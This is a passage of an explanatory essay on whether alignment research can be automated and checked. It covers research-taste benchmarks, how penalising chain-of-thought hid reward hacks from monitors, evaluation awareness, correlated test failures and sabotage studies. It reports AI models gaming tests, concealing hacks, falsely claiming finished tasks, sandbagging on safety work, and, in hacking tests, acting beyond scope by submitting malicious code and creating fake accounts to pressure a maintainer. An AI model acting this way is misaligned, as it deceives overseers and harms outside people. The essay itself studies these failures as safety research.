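Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Part of the difficulty is that, on those 18, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, though the instructions had told the researchers not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

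The answer key may be unreliable. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and an expert may need much longer to notice that an experiment can't work. A model that scored 100 percent would have learned what these ten people liked, and nobody has tested whether the proposals they liked lead to better research.

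Other benchmarks compare models' answers with what actually happened. *TastyBench* tests whether models can tell which of two papers gained citations faster. They did badly, but its creators suspect that citations are a poor proxy for quality. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* compares a model's suggestions for continuing a safety project with what the researchers did in the finished paper. But the paper may already be in the model's training data. One commenter disputed the post's findings about this, because it listed a model as having memorised a paper that came out two months after the model did. Using unpublished projects would avoid the problem, as unpublished structures do in CASP, but a good idea that the original researchers never had would still count as wrong.

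*Aligning Autoresearch* describes a benchmark based on failed research, such as medical treatments that later trials discredited. An agent proposes an idea and loses marks if others have already tried it and given up. In another benchmark, the agent judges whether a scientist's reply resolved a reviewer's objection, and the reviewer's next response serves as the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.4 out of 100 on the first and 65.9 on the second. Each has only ten tasks, and neither is specific to alignment. An AI agent built both, following detailed human instructions. When the agent chose and built a benchmark by itself, Opus 5 scored 98, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement.

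Models do much better when an experiment decides who was right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models planned a series of experiments on eight problems in general AI research, and a fixed coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same result. Models may do better here than on *TASTE* partly because running experiments lets them correct a bad first idea. Safety researchers often have no such experiment to run, and a second opinion may then be the only check.

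The table gives the best result for each problem and what even a perfect score would leave open.

| Original question | Checkable form | Best result so far | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people supervise a system that knows more than they do? | Prove that the honest side can win a debate | Proofs for idealised debaters; human judges 88% right in one experiment, against 60% without help | Evidence with shared flaws, and questions with no text to quote |
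| Will a network give good answers? | Prove a lower limit on its accuracy | About 95% guaranteed for a one-layer network that is right 99.9% of the time | Large networks, and a formal definition of a good answer |
| Will an AI system cause harm? | Prove that it meets a specification in a model of the world | Proved properties of aircraft networks with 300 units | Whether the specification and the model are right |
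| Does a model have a hidden objective? | Find one that researchers planted | Three of four human teams; 42% for pooled AI agents | Whether natural flaws look like planted ones |
| How does a network reach its answers? | Recover a circuit that is known in advance | Benchmarks can rank methods; sparse autoencoders did no better than raw activity at finding known steps | Skills too complex for anyone to write a key |
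| How often will a model fail? | Estimate its average output from its weights | In some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling | Trained and deep networks, and failures too rare to sample |
| Which safety research is worth doing? | Predict which proposal experts prefer | 60%, against an estimated 77% for experts | Whether the experts' choices lead to better research |

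## What is lost when an alignment question is turned into a score?

A company about to release an AI model wants to know whether it will do what people intend once millions of them are using it. No program can grade an answer to that question. The company can measure how often the model deceives a simulated customer, and AI agents can search for training methods that lower that rate. But somebody still has to judge how well the rate predicts the model's behaviour in general, and experts can disagree about that even when they have the same results.

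Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though nobody can write down exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned with *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically wrong. They expect many of these in alignment research, and fewer in *capabilities research*, which aims to make models more able. A capabilities team can change how it trains a model, run a benchmark and keep the change if the score rises. Even alignment work that looks crisp depends on many small judgements. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model must choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to set up and how to interpret what the model does.

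### The score measures a stand-in

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. Anthropic relied on such reasoning when it estimated how often its research agents had cheated. But written reasoning is only a proxy for what a model is doing, and training can make it less reliable.

In a small Google training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, so anyone who tracked only those terms would have thought the penalty was working. Yet signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that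 the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, from 100 to 126 for example, the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Goodhart's law predicts that the score and the behaviour will diverge, but the Google run also made the model's reasoning less useful for detecting that divergence. By the end of the run, a person who read only the reasoning would have missed more than a third of the hacks.

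Developers can avoid this mistake by keeping the measurement out of training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same idea supports held-out audits, such as the one that confirmed most of the agents' fixes in Anthropic's ten-failure study. However, a developer who gets a bad audit result will probably change the training and run the audit again, and after enough repetitions is hill-climbing on the audit too, though more slowly.

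### Models that suspect a test

An audit is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that signs of such awareness rose from 1 or 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in some experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed the awareness and decreased when they added it, so a model that recognises a test may look safer than it is.

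Newer models seem to notice tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model internally treated an audit as a test, and a judge then rated whether this had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

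cheema's complaint is that Anthropic does not estimate how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Both matter. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, which would make it look too safe. It might also go along with a harmful request because the situation is obviously artificial, which would make it look too dangerous.

OpenAI found an effect in the second direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six handled these worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

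Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

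A smaller experiment points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The finding may also be compatible with OpenAI's, because the added line hints at what the test measures as well as revealing that it is a test.

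On peralice's wider set of planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, while the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30 percent of the time. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental flaw. The two models seem to peralice to lie and exploit weak scoring about equally often. If so, much of Fable 5.2's better score comes from recognising when a shortcut has been planted.

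OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use. This is the most direct remedy, since a company can observe the behaviour it cares about and correct the test to match. It works for things agents do every day, such as responding to a warning, but not for an action so harmful that it must never happen even once.

### No safe way to run the final test

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tasks that are "unsafe to verify", meaning that the more directly researchers measure the outcome, the more dangerous the measurement becomes. Griffin compares these tasks to drug testing. Giving a new drug to patients would be the surest way to learn whether it is deadly, but it might kill them. Drug companies therefore begin with cells in a dish, which is much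 safer and much less informative.

Capabilities research faces a milder version of the problem. Suppose an agent proposes a way to train a better sales assistant. The developers can run a benchmark, then try the assistant with a few customers, then release it and count the revenue. A mistake does more damage at each stage, but the company will usually survive it and learn from it. Griffin points out that the answers to even vague questions, such as whether a research idea is good, eventually affect benchmark scores or profits. Testing whether a model is more capable is usually safe, though the more capable model may still be dangerous.

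For alignment, the equivalent of a full release would be to deploy a superintelligent system that might have the wrong aims, wait to see whether it caused a catastrophe, and then correct it. Nobody could run that experiment twice, so researchers have to use a safer measure, such as whether alignment research looks good to human reviewers. Griffin doubts that optimising for this would be wise.

Other sciences have recovered from serious errors of judgement because evidence eventually exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Physicists gave up the idea because of an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Psychology, whose hypotheses are harder to test, has corrected its errors less well. In alignment, an error in a safety assessment might be discovered only after a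 company had relied on the assessment to release a dangerous model.

Griffin concludes that alignment research could fall behind even if alignment is solvable. Researchers need to solve it for each level of capability before systems of that level exist. An agent that speeds up both alignment and capabilities research would make this harder if it speeds up capabilities research more.

The argument is strong for irreversible disasters, but many alignment failures are reversible. A sycophantic chatbot annoys its users, and its developers can retrain it. Even quite serious failures can provide feedback while doing tolerable harm. In July 2026, AISI discovered that models had gone beyond their instructions in a test of hacking skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated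 network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, and AISI and Anthropic investigated why it had happened, learning something about the model's alignment without needing an alignment benchmark. They were also lucky, since a more capable model might have succeeded. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, which is sensible but makes the test less like the real world.

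The optimistic reply is to proceed in small steps. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people should aim first for an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has called this a minimum viable product for alignment. The system would not have to be superintelligent, so people would have a better chance of checking its work, and it could then help them align stronger systems.

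Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early Claude Opus 4.8 is the closest trial so far, but nobody has tried a long series of such steps. If each step carried an independent 2 percent chance that people would wrongly approve a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten steps would be about 18 percent. A dangerous model approved early could also sabotage the research on its successors.

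### Adding up the evidence

No single test can establish that a model is safe, so a company has to combine many results into what Bowkis and colleagues call an *overall safety assessment*. In their plan, this is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate may be badly wrong even if each result is correct.

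If three tests each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it 0.1 percent of the time when their mistakes are independent and 10 percent of the time when they always fail together.

Most real cases lie somewhere between. Suppose that a share *s* of dangerous models can fool every test, perhaps by recognising tests in general. The tests fail independently on the remaining models, each with probability *q*. The chance that all three miss is then

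$$s+(1-s)\,q^3,\qquad\text{where } s+(1-s)\,q=0.1,$$

so that each test by itself still misses 10 percent. The last column of the table starts from an assumed 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous and gives the chance that remains after it passes all three tests. It assumes that a safe model always passes.

| How the tests fail | All three miss a dangerous model | Chance that a model which passes is dangerous |
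|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| A tenth of each test's misses have a shared cause | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Half of each test's misses have a shared cause | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Always together | 10% | 2.4% |

If even a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, the three tests together are 11 times as likely to miss a dangerous model as they would be if they were independent. Adding seven more tests with the same weakness would reduce the chance of missing one only from 1.1 to 1.0 percent, while adding a single test that can catch the models in *s* would reduce it far more.

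Errors in alignment research can have many shared causes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong. Agents that write such papers may also share weights and training data, and the papers' human reviewers may share biases.

Comparing studies two at a time may not reveal dependence among them. If you toss two coins and record whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether the two match, any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

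Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a real attempt at this kind of judgement. One of its claims is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Four lines of evidence support it:

| Evidence | Anthropic's verdict on unknown severe misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
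| The training these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Each of the four verdicts is weaker than the conclusion. Together they can support it, but how strongly depends on whether they could be wrong for the same reason. If earlier models had also hidden a problem by recognising tests, the evidence for the first and last verdicts would be misleading. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

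Safety engineers already have some tools for this, such as the *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram of which claims depend on which others, with a probability for each. A reviewer can use it to calculate how doubt about one assumption affects the conclusion, but it covers only the dependencies that somebody has noticed. A company could instead rely on a few decisive studies, which would be easier to combine, but it would have to trust whoever selected them.

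Bowkis and colleagues also suggest turning part of the problem into a score. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. Better predictions would earn the first agent a higher score. This could save reviewers much reading, but it would not expose a mistake that runs through the whole body of research, because a faithful summary would repeat it.

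### Failures that nobody has named

A failure can't be scored until somebody has noticed and described it. Cheng's example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A model with this ability might be able to hide a plan from a monitor. Nobody knew about the ability when Google released the model, because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures it, did not exist yet.

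A failure can also go unnoticed in data that a company already has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking skill. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case only in August, seven months after it happened.

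Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases again, but no others as serious. Machines do this kind of work well, and people could never have read so many transcripts. But the search became possible only after someone knew what to look for, and its result depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

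Choosing what to look for is a different kind of work from improving a known score. Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a clear numerical measure improves | Reducing a model's rate of sycophancy |
| Normal science | They run experiments, test predictions and interpret the results | Finding out how a network represents a false statement |
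| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Working out which dangers a safety plan should cover |

The division does not depend on how much original thought the research takes. Einstein's theory of relativity took a great deal, but it would not count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Philosophy and long-range forecasting would count, and Carlsmith thinks people have a much weaker record of settling disagreements in those fields than in the natural sciences.

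Research can also move from one row to another. Early writing about AI systems that deceive their trainers was almost entirely conceptual because no system could do this yet. Researchers can now test some of those ideas on real models. This helps only if it happens before somebody has to rely on the answer.

People have chosen most of the scores that agents now optimise. OpenAI researchers, for instance, invented the weak-to-strong measure that Anthropic's agents worked on. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually propose their own measures. A flaw in one of those would be harder for people to spot, and would affect every later study that optimised for that measure. Models don't yet seem ready to choose measures, since even the best one was barely better than chance at picking the safety proposals that experts preferred.

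### Can crisp work help with the fuzzy part?

Carlsmith still thinks people have "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research, and he expects progress on its crisp parts to help with the rest, most simply by saving time. Leike has long argued that AI systems should take over research tasks as they become able to do them, so that people can concentrate on what remains. The automated-researcher studies support part of this, since agents ran large numbers of experiments cheaply. But people then have more results to interpret, and how much time they save depends on how much less effort it takes to review an agent's work than to do it themselves.

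OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu in 2022, predicts that it will. They believed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with help from AI. Carlsmith also argues that anyone who hopes to solve alignment without AI must already believe that human researchers can recognise a good solution. If they can, they should also be able to recognise one that an AI system has found.

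Carlsmith sees a weakness in this argument. People who review a colleague's work rely partly on trusting that she tried to get it right, and they usually have good reason to. They have less reason to trust an AI system in this way. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29 percent of attempts.

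An AI reviewer's criticisms are also easier to check than its assurances. If it says a safety plan ignores some danger, a person can usually check whether the danger is real, but the only way to check a report that the plan leaves nothing out is to search for omissions again. Safety assessments depend heavily on such assurances.

Better tools might narrow the gap. AI agents that can do ordinary experimental work could test hundreds of versions of debate, or study the inside of neural networks far more thoroughly than people have time to. Carlsmith thinks people could then use the best of these methods to evaluate conceptual research. He also expects commercial incentives to help, because companies that want AI to design products or cure cancer will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

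None of this is certain to work. Carlsmith compares the hardest cases to asking a large team of ordinary internet workers to judge a new string theory paper. Dividing the paper into small questions and having AI systems debate each one might not help the workers enough. Market pressure may also come too late if AI companies automate their own research before anyone automates the other sciences.

Training on crisp tasks might carry over to fuzzy ones, and people would then not need to mark the fuzzy ones. Models already write well, though no program can score good writing, which may be an example of this. Bowkis and colleagues are not persuaded, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and companies have trained models on those judgements. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence that training would carry over to tasks people judge poorly.

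Suppose a company wants an agent that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. It could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those have known answers. The agent might learn a lot about what makes models honest, or it might learn only what makes them pass the existing tests. To find out which, the company would need a reliable way to judge the experiments the agent designs, and it chose the prediction task because it didn't have one.

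All these replies are weaker if the AI systems are trying to mislead people. AISI looked for this and found no case in which a model sabotaged safety research without prompting. When it placed models partway through a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warns that its methods are still in development and that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the results. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra does worse work when a task is presented as safety research.

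Researchers can test some of the optimists' claims now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions whose answers an expert can judge but other people cannot. Non-experts would judge the answers with various kinds of AI help, and comparing their judgments with the expert's would show which kind worked best. Another option is to use research that finished after a model's training ended, so that researchers know the outcome but the training data doesn't include it. Both methods depend on people who already know the answer, so they can test AI help only up to the level of the best human experts. The first step of Carlsmith's plan requires no more than that.
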